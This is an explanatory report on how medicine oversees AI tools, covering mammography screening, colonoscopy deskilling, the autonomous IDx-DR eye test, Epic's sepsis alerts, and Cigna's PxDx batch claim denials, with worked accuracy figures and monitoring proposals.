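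The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 420 diagnoses in total and the control group 355, although the groups were almost equal in size and randomisation should have given them about the same number of tumours. Some of the 65 additional women presumably have a tumour that would have surfaced after the two years, and early detection may benefit them. Others may have one that would never have troubled them. Both kinds of detection raise the measured sensitivity. If early detection explains most of the difference, the next screening rounds should find more cancers in the control group than in the AI group.

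For most women in the AI group, the software replaced the second radiologist. It was not an independent reader, because the remaining radiologist saw its score and marks. Evidence from Dratsch and colleagues suggests that radiologists sometimes accepted its errors. MASAI compared two complete ways of working and did not count how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected, so it cannot show how often this happened. It does show that any such errors did not outweigh the cancers that the software helped to find. The trial used one AI system, one make of mammography equipment and fairly experienced radiologists in one country. A clinic with a weaker program or less experienced staff could get a different balance.

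Some summaries also go beyond the trial's findings. The clinical reference service epocrates concludes that "AI-enabled single reading may be a viable alternative" to double reading. In MASAI, two radiologists still read the tenth of examinations most likely to show cancer, so the results do not justify dropping the second radiologist for those examinations.

### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

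A radiologist can go back to a mammogram, but a physician doing a colonoscopy sees each stretch of bowel for a few seconds. Software for this examination analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and the physician decides whether to remove it. Researchers usually measure the software's effect by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into cancer).

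The software generally raises this rate. Baydili and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which it rose by about 20%, and a trial in 12 English hospitals in which it rose from 48.4% to 56.6%. The benefit is less clear for advanced growths, which matter most. In a Spanish screening programme, physicians found them in 34.8% of examinations with the software and 34.6% without it.

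All of these trials measured what physicians do while the software is on. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how physicians perform without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 physicians had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

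The authors suggest that physicians who regularly work with the software become less attentive and less motivated without it. This would be deskilling, the loss of a skill from leaving it to a machine. It would also weaken the case for human oversight, because a physician who searches less well on her own is less likely to notice a polyp the software missed.

The study was observational, however, and something else may have changed when the centres introduced the software. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Physicians doing many more examinations may be tired or hurried. The patients could also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, for instance if more of them came for a follow-up soon after having polyps removed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures,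 although a habit of attention might change faster.

The examinations done with the software give another reason for doubt, because their adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same centres had reached before they introduced it. Since the software raised detection in most randomised trials, this suggests that something lowered the rate both with and without it, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Deskilling could still explain part of the fall if physicians also searched less carefully with the software on and it found only some of what they missed.

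The study had no comparison group of centres that had not introduced the software, so detection in Poland may have been falling anyway. A firmer test would randomly assign physicians to work with or without the software for several months, then have all of them work without it, on similar patients and with the same number of examinations per day.

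## Diabetic eye disease: a diagnosis no physician reviews

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that less than half of patients with diabetes keep to the schedule.

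In April 2018 FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in the primary care clinics that patients with diabetes already visit. Its developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore. Abràmoff and colleagues call it the first autonomous diagnostic AI system FDA authorised in any field of medicine. FocalPoint already issued results for some cervical smears without human review, but only negative ones. IDx-DR issues both positive and negative results without requiring a physician to interpret the photographs.

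### One patient's examination

A 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes sees his family doctor about his blood sugar. During the visit, a medical assistant seats him at a retinal camera and takes two photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The assistant needs no background in eye care. The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training.

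The assistant sends the photographs to the company's server, where a first program checks whether they are sharp and well exposed and show the right area. If they fail, the assistant retakes them. Under the trial's protocol, after three failed attempts the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

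A second program looks for the signs that eye specialists use, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result. This takes less than a minute, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*. Drug Discovery and Development's report of FDA's announcement lists two possible results. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye care professional; otherwise, the patient has another test in 12 months. A patient whose photographs are unusable even after drops should also see a specialist, because he may have a cataract or severe retinopathy.

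The family doctor tells the patient the result and arranges any referral. She may never have learned to judge a retinal photograph, and nobody asks her to countersign the result.

### What takes the place of a supervisor

The software reports only whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. The FDA authorised it for use with one model of camera, in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. "More than mild" means that at least one eye has retinal damage at level 35 or higher on the ETDRS scale, a standard grading system, or macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. Specialists' guidelines use the same threshold, recommending yearly follow-up for patients below it and an evaluation for possible treatment for those above it, so a yes or no is enough to decide what the clinic does next.

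Because the software checks only for diabetic eye disease, a patient with a negative result may still have another eye disease. Eleven participants in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. A specialist looking at the same photographs might have mentioned the enlarged cup. FDA addressed this with a warning on the label that the test does not screen for glaucoma.

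The trial enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care practices in 2017. IDx paid for it, and the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the results and images from the company until the trial ended. After each participant's test, a certified photographer took a second set of images with another camera. These covered more than twice as much of the retina, in stereo, and included a cross-sectional scan that shows swelling. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's result.

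This is a firmer standard than most peer review, because the readers applied a written scale to images made for the purpose. It was also a harder test for the software than earlier ones. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where experts had graded the same photographs that the software analyzed, but sensitivity was ten points lower in the clinics.

The authorisation resembles entrusting a resident with a single task, except that a resident's supervisors continue to see her work, whereas the trial lasted seven months.

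### Results for a thousand patients

Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the reading centre. The software detected more than mild disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Both estimates exceed Abràmoff and colleagues' targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, extends below the target, and the trial's formal test had only to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

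Halfway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to make sure they had enough cases. Among the 500 analysed participants whom they had recruited without this step, 97 (19%) had more than mild retinopathy. With a prevalence of 20%, 1,000 patients with usable photographs would divide as follows:

| | Disease present (200) | Disease absent (800) |
|---|---|---|
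| Software refers | 174 | 74 |
| Software clears | 26 | 726 |

About 70% of the patients the software referred (174 of 248) would have the disease, as would 3.4% of those it cleared. If the prevalence were 10%, the software would miss only 13 people, but nearly half of its referrals would be false alarms.

The 26 missed patients would mostly have milder forms of the disease. Judged against the photographic standard, the software missed one of the 38 trial participants whose disease threatened their sight, and it caught all 16 with the most advanced stage. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina that was visible on the cross-sectional scan, missing 3 of 19. For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies show that specialists also miss disease, but they involved other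 patients, so they do not prove that the software is better.

### Who answers for a wrong result

An attending is accountable for a resident's errors because he could have checked the resident's work. The family doctor cannot check IDx-DR's diagnosis, so someone else has to be accountable for it. According to the American Medical Association (AMA) article *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*, Abràmoff regards liability as "essential" and compares the company to a doctor, who is liable for her own diagnosis. AMA policy, as quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice*, is that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, confirms that the manufacturer assumes liability by contract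 and calls the arrangement exceptional.

A company that promises to pay for misdiagnoses has a financial reason to prevent them, but its promise covers only the diagnosis. The clinic still decides whom to test, takes the photographs, explains the result and makes the referral. It would be hard to blame the developer if an assistant photographed the wrong patient or nobody passed on a positive result. The physician's duties under malpractice law are a separate matter.

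The AMA has since added conditions. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that autonomous tools must now work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". IDx-DR can meet this condition because it is a prescription device, and a physician can order each examination. But directing the use of a test is much less than supervising it, because a physician can order the test without ever looking at the patient's retina.

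Since 2021, US clinics have also been able to bill for retinal imaging that software interprets at the point of care, using procedure code 92229. Unlike Medicare's rule for scans in teaching hospitals, the code does not require a physician to read the images. AEYE Health (2026), which sells a competing system, describes a process in which a nurse or medical assistant takes the photographs and software adds the result to the patient's record, alerts ophthalmology if it is positive, and automates the billing. The clinic is paid for completing the examination, whether or not the patient sees a specialist.

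### Use and referrals since authorisation

Fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023, according to an analysis cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a 2025 review. Cost is a plausible reason for the low rate. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* put the price of the camera alone at $15,000 to $22,000 in 2020. Competition has grown since then, and in July 2026 Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy* reported the clearance of another system.

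Recent evidence on accuracy is favourable but uneven. Galindez, Wang and colleagues judged LumineticsCore reliable in 225 patients at a New Orleans hospital, 69% of them African American (*Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*). An independent comparison of several products in the English screening service, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading* (2025), found high sensitivity for the more serious disease, but the products flagged from 4.3% to 61.4% of people without visible retinopathy. A trial of one product is therefore weak evidence of how another would perform. In England human graders would read the flagged images, whereas an American clinic would refer those patients.

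Unusable photographs can be a bigger problem in practice than in the trial, where only 4% of participants ended without a result. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies of what happens after screening. In one of them, by Dow and colleagues, clinics used IDx-DR without pupil-widening drops, and 35% of images were ungradable.

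Leigh and colleagues mainly studied whether referred patients went to their appointments. Patients screened with AI were 1.89 times as likely to go as those screened under the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as low, because the studies differed widely and several also added reminders, scheduling calls or advice.

Two of the six studies used IDx-DR. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, 16 of 25 (64%) went to an eye specialist after a positive result, compared with 18 of 83 (22%) in a group that the clinic referred without any test. Those 25 knew that the software had found a problem, while most of the 83 had no reason to suspect one, so the two rates measure somewhat different decisions. Dow and colleagues, who counted only visits to one university eye institute, found 35.5% attendance with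 the software and 12.0% when people graded the photographs remotely. A trial in Rwanda, with another system, isolated the effect of giving patients their results sooner. Attendance was 51.5% among patients who heard at once and 39.6% among those who waited three to five days.

The software's benefit depends largely on these rates. Suppose that half of the 200 people with disease, or 100, would have seen a specialist under the old schedule, and that the specialist would have recognised every case. If the software examination replaces those visits, the clinic does better only if more than 57% of the 174 people it refers keep their appointments. In New Orleans, 29.8% of patients with positive results missed theirs, and at that rate about 122 of the 174 would see a specialist. At the 35.5% attendance in Dow's study, only 62 would, although that could still be an improvement for a clinic whose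 patients seldom went before. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) evaluated a public health programme in which only 9 of 64 referred patients saw an ophthalmologist, and the most common reason for not going was the harvest.

### A decline that the clinic would not see

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper on retinal software, objects that autonomous systems gain speed and access but lose "any continual feedback signal". The software may stay the same while a camera ages, a trained assistant leaves or the mix of patients changes. In the public health programme, agreement between the software and the reference grading rose from a kappa of 0 in February to 0.71 in June, which the researchers attributed mainly to better photographs. They could see the improvement because they had a reference grading. A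 clinic that relies on the software alone has none, so it would not see a fall of the same size.

The clinic's own statistics would not help much either. A clinic that tests 200 patients a year at 20% prevalence should get about 50 positive results and miss about 5 people with the disease. If the software's sensitivity fell to 70%, the clinic would get 43 positive results and miss 12 people. The yearly count of positives commonly varies by six or seven through chance alone, so the drop would look like ordinary variation. The specialists who receive the referrals could notice a rise in false alarms, but they do not see the patients whom the software wrongly cleared.

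In its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test can find what an earlier one missed. This is reasonable if the patient comes back, but the software will probably repeat a mistake until the disease gets worse. When operators tested 24 people ten times each, 23 of them got the same result every time. FDA also expected some missed patients to have their yearly examination by a specialist anyway, but the main argument for the software is that so many patients skip that examination.

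That argument is still strong. In the randomised trial among young people, everyone offered the software completed the screening, while only 22% of the comparison group saw a specialist. For someone who would otherwise have had no examination, a test that finds 87% of cases is a large gain, and even at 70% it would find most of them. A patient who gives up a specialist's examination for the software gains less and could be worse off if its accuracy declined, and failing to measure that decline helps neither patient.

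Physicians could check the software's accuracy in use without reviewing every case. FDA's special conditions for retinal software include no equivalent of the 10% re-examination in cytology laboratories. They cover testing before sale, training, labelling and changes to the software, but do not require anyone to measure accuracy in use. If specialists re-read the photographs of 1,000 patients with negative results, they should find about 34 with disease if sensitivity matched the trial's, and about 76 if it had fallen to 70%, a difference too large to be due to chance. The manufacturer reports more than 1,000 clinics using its software, so it would need about one patient from each.

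## Sepsis alerts: errors that no single physician can see

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, according to federal figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, fit many other illnesses. Hospitals therefore use software that scans every patient's record and alerts staff to those at risk.

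A physician who receives such an alert can examine the patient, order tests, start treatment or dismiss the alert. The software does nothing to the patient by itself, so physicians appear to supervise it more closely than they supervise IDx-DR. But the most widely used of these programs performed poorly for years before anyone published an independent test.

### How the alert works

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, built from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model applies a fixed weight to each item it uses from a patient's record and combines the weighted items into a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, explains in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the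 percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. At a hospital that Aquino described in CAP Today in 2019, a pop-up appeared at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but causes more false alarms. *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (CAP Today, 2019) gives Epic's own figures for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. It was 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40.

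### The test at Michigan

The first independent test that drew wide attention came from Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's academic hospital in 2018 and 2019. With the hospital's threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the stays divided as follows:

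| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

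Singh, who worked on the study, attributes the gap mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. The company had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that supports this explanation. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that physicians had created because they already suspected sepsis.

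Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also pointed to 183 patients whom the model would probably have identified and whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have helped them. But staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged stays for each such patient (6,971 divided by 183). A higher threshold would have reduced that work, but the model would then have flagged fewer than a third of the sepsis cases.

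Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a later evaluation from Tufts, cites AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It outperformed the original at all of them. To compare the sites, they set each threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases it had scored:

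| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The last column also matters because the model's scores in the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available. If the excluded patients count as misses, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. The 42% figure may overstate the harm, because the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so physicians had probably recognised many of these patients quickly.

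Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the second version before using it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 encounters and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. At a threshold of 9, it flagged 82% of sepsis cases under the definition used to train it, with a positive predictive value of 11.4%. The positive predictive value was 6.8% under a standard definition used for hospital quality reporting and 5.9% under another used for public health surveillance.

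The second version also depends less on physicians' suspicions. Its AUC under the training definition did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores generated after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. However, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after the first order for lactate, a blood test that physicians often use when they suspect sepsis.

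Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%. They caution that the odds may have fallen because the hospital started to count milder cases. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

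### What a physician on the ward could notice

At the rates in the 2021 study, a physician responsible for 200 hospital stays would get alerts for about 36 patients, of whom 4 would have sepsis. Another 9 would have sepsis without an alert.

She soon learns that most alerts are false, but most would also be false with a much better model. With the sensitivity and specificity that the revised version achieved in Oregon, she would get about 30 alerts, 8 of them correct. The better model catches nearly twice as many cases, but the difference between 4 correct alerts out of 36 and 8 out of 30 could easily be due to chance, so she can't reliably tell from her own patients which model she has.

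The 9 patients without an alert are even harder to notice. The physician may treat some of them once they are plainly ill, but the screen doesn't show that an alert was missed, and a colleague on another shift may make the diagnosis. To find the model's misses, someone has to check every patient who had sepsis for an earlier alert, whereas a physician responding to alerts starts with the patients who had one.

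Even the alerts she does see are hard to supervise. If she dismissed every one without looking, she would be right 88% of the time, but she would ignore every case the model caught. If an alert follows her own order for a blood culture, it seems to confirm her judgement, although the model may only be reflecting it. Frequent false alarms encourage her to ignore the model and apparent agreement encourages her to trust it, but neither is a good measure of its accuracy.

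### What the hospital has to do instead

The hospital has the data that the physician lacks. Before switching a model on, it can run the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare the scores with its own patients' outcomes. It has to choose a definition of sepsis, count the missed cases, and set a threshold that produces no more alerts than its staff can answer. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researcher Alon Bergman calls this local validation "nonnegotiable", because a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients.

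Once the model is live, the hospital needs to repeat the count regularly and record what staff do with the alerts. A high override rate proves little when most alerts are false. The hospital can learn more by reviewing dismissed alerts for patients who turned out to have sepsis, and wards where staff dismiss nearly every alert.

The patients can change as well. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the daily number of sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, Piatek reports, which is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the increase was appropriate because the remaining patients were sicker, but the model may also have become less accurate for patients unlike those it was built on. Nurses at Michigan complained that the volume was untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts. Bedside staff can therefore detect a surge in alerts, but they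 would be much less likely to complain if a software update or a renamed laboratory test stopped the alerts. The hospital has to watch for falls in volume too. It also needs someone with the authority to switch the model off, and a plan for finding sepsis without it.

These counts can be wrong too, because hospitals usually identify sepsis from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a physician to place those orders, the patient may count as a case of sepsis and the alert as correct, even if the patient had no infection. If nobody suspects or treats a patient's sepsis, the case is not counted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their 2026 evaluation. A hospital could have physicians read a sample of charts from patients with no alert and no treatment, although reviewers often disagree about such charts.

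### Evaluating a model like a physician

Hospitals can apply much of their ongoing practice evaluation of physicians to software. A silent run serves the same purpose as the close review of a newly hired physician, and no patient depends on the result. A hospital can also approve the software one setting at a time, as it does with physicians' privileges. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the model's AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so a hospital might reasonably use it only in the emergency department.

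A hospital also has far more data on a model than on a single surgeon, because the model scores every patient. But a good record at other hospitals is weaker evidence for a model than for a surgeon, as the range of thresholds from 14 to 37 suggests. One update can also change the model at many hospitals at once.

Oversight of physicians and oversight of sepsis models differ most in their consequences. A hospital can check the National Practitioner Data Bank to see whether a physician has lost privileges, but it has no comparable register for sepsis models.

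### Guidance and a voluntary certificate

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups, issued guidance on these tasks in September 2025. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends that each organisation:

- name people responsible for AI systems and keep its governing board informed
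- ask vendors how they tested a product and whether they will validate it on local patients
- test products regularly after installation, more often if they influence clinical decisions
- agree with vendors on who monitors the product and how the hospital will learn of updates
- report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation

The last recommendation could spread warnings between hospitals, but reporting is voluntary and conceals the hospital's identity. The guidance also lets each hospital decide how often to test a model and what result is poor enough to switch it off.

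In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certificate for healthcare organizations. Its officers told Healthcare Dive that applicants need some form of register of their AI products, a way to track changes to them, and continuing monitoring. The first recipient was Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals. Certification took three weeks, but the system had been running its internal governance for four years, according to Healthcare Dive's report on the award. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) presents the certificate as a sign that it has safeguards, monitoring and accountability. But Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the programme does not validate individual products. A certified hospital has therefore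 shown that it has a process for checking its sepsis model, but it has not shown that the model works.

Evidence on how many hospitals carry out such checks is limited. Wong and colleagues (2026) write that health systems commonly adopt prediction tools without internal validation, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Only 27% of clinicians know how their organisation handles AI governance, according to a Wolters Kluwer report that Healthcare Dive cites.

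### The cost for a small hospital

Validation requires people who can extract records, define cases and interpret the results, and a 25-bed hospital needs much the same skills as one with 1,000 beds. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that many small or underfunded hospitals lack such staff and have to rely on their clinicians, who cannot see the model's overall error rate from the bedside.

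Small hospitals also have fewer cases to learn from. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. A hospital that measured a sensitivity of 60% from about 50 cases could only conclude that the true figure was probably between 46% and 74%. That range excludes the 33% that Michigan found in 2021. A hospital would need about 190 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. Collecting them would take each of the small hospitals about 20 months and each of the system's two academic centres less than three weeks.

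The Joint Commission kept its requirements loose for this reason. One of its officers told Healthcare Dive that in some hospitals the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler and draws blood. The fee depends on an organisation's type and size. Looser requirements make the certificate affordable, but they also let a small hospital qualify with less testing, even though it may have the fewest other protections.

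A small hospital that belongs to a larger system can share the system's analysts, though its patients may differ from those at the other hospitals. An independent hospital could let the vendor do the monitoring, which the guidance permits, but Epic's early figures are a reason to ask for the underlying counts. A nurse could also check by hand whether an alert had come before treatment in each sepsis case. At 20 minutes a case and about nine cases a month, this would take about three hours. It would miss undiagnosed patients, but it would reveal a model that fails to flag most known cases. A hospital that cannot spare three hours a month has good reason to leave the alerts off, since the evidence that they save lives is still weak.

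## Insurance denials: physician signatures on software decisions

US health insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary, which means roughly that it suits the patient's condition by accepted clinical standards. They check this through utilization management, which is meant to avoid the cost of unnecessary treatment, according to the National Law Review. An insurer may review care before it is given (prior authorisation), during a hospital or nursing home stay, or after the clinic has billed for it.

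A nurse normally screens a claim first, and one of the insurer's own physicians, called a medical director, then reviews it. Many states require a physician's review only if the insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. In California, for example, other staff may approve a request, but only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the matter may deny it as medically unnecessary. The rule protects patients, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. But the physician works for the insurer, which saves money on each denial and saves more if the review is short.

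### PxDx: a list and a batch of signatures

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, Cheryl Dopke, had signed the denial letter. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Dopke had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, based on internal company records.

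Cigna called the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software flagged incoming claims that did not match the list. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Two others complained that the flagged claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender, so a conscientious reviewer would have had little information to work with.

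Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna declined to explain further. In a later statement reported by The Hospitalist, it described the technology as a way to verify the coding of standard, low-cost procedures. As former employees describe it, PxDx applies a fixed list and does not learn from data, so it is an AI system only in the broad sense that includes rule-based programs.

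A pure coding check would need no physician. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes, automatically reject claims with the wrong codes, but they do not automatically reject claims on medical grounds. Van Terheyden's letter gave a medical ground, and many states require a physician to review denials of that kind. Cigna also pointed out that PxDx reviews take place after treatment and so deny nobody care. That is true of this test, although a patient left with a $350 bill may hesitate to have another test.

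The system's savings depended on skipping the review. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. If a nurse and a physician had reviewed each claim, the reviews would have cost more than the denials saved.

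Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, defends it by saying that it identifies claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" requiring many more doctors. He has a point if the list is sound, because reading a patient's file adds nothing when the test is useless for the diagnosis. But a diagnosis code may not capture why a doctor ordered a test, and an error in the list affects every patient with that combination of codes. A physician could check the list by reading a random sample of the mismatched claims in full, which would take less time than reading every claim and be more useful than signing them all.

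Without such a check, Cigna would learn of mistakes mainly from appeals, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have shown. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's decision shows that a physician can consult the records and still decide badly.

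### The most that a reviewer can have read

According to documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. If it takes five minutes to open a file and read the relevant parts, the doctors could have read at most about 1,200 files in that time, or 0.4% of the total.

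The same limit applies to any reviewer. If the average time per case is *t* and a proper examination takes at least *m*, then

share of cases examined ≤ *t* / *m*

This is Markov's inequality. It holds however the reviewers divided their time, so an insurer cannot rebut it by replying that some reviews were careful despite the low average. Even if a careful review takes only 30 seconds, the limit for PxDx rises to just 4%.

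Even when nobody has recorded how long a physician spent on each case, the number of cases limits what the average could have been. Dopke denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she signed about 3,000 denials a day and had an average of 9.5 seconds for each. US law limits a laboratory worker to 100 cervical smears a day. At five minutes per file, her claims would have kept about 32 physicians busy full time over the same period. The count of denials comes from an internal spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors said that its PxDx column counted denials, and the company did not answer detailed questions about the spreadsheet.

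The calculation can rule out careful review but cannot prove that it took place. A physician with ten minutes per case may only glance at the software's recommendation and agree with it, and her signature would look the same as if she had reviewed the case carefully. The signature proves that the insurer has a checkpoint and that a named physician authorised the denial, which matters for accountability, but it does not show that she formed her own judgement.

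Other records would be more informative. A log could show which documents she opened and for how long, and the insurer could count how often she overruled the software. A rate near zero is a warning sign, although a very accurate program would also produce one. To find out which explanation is right, the insurer could add some deliberately wrong denials to her queue and count how many she stops, much as Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists.

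### nH Predict: days in a nursing home

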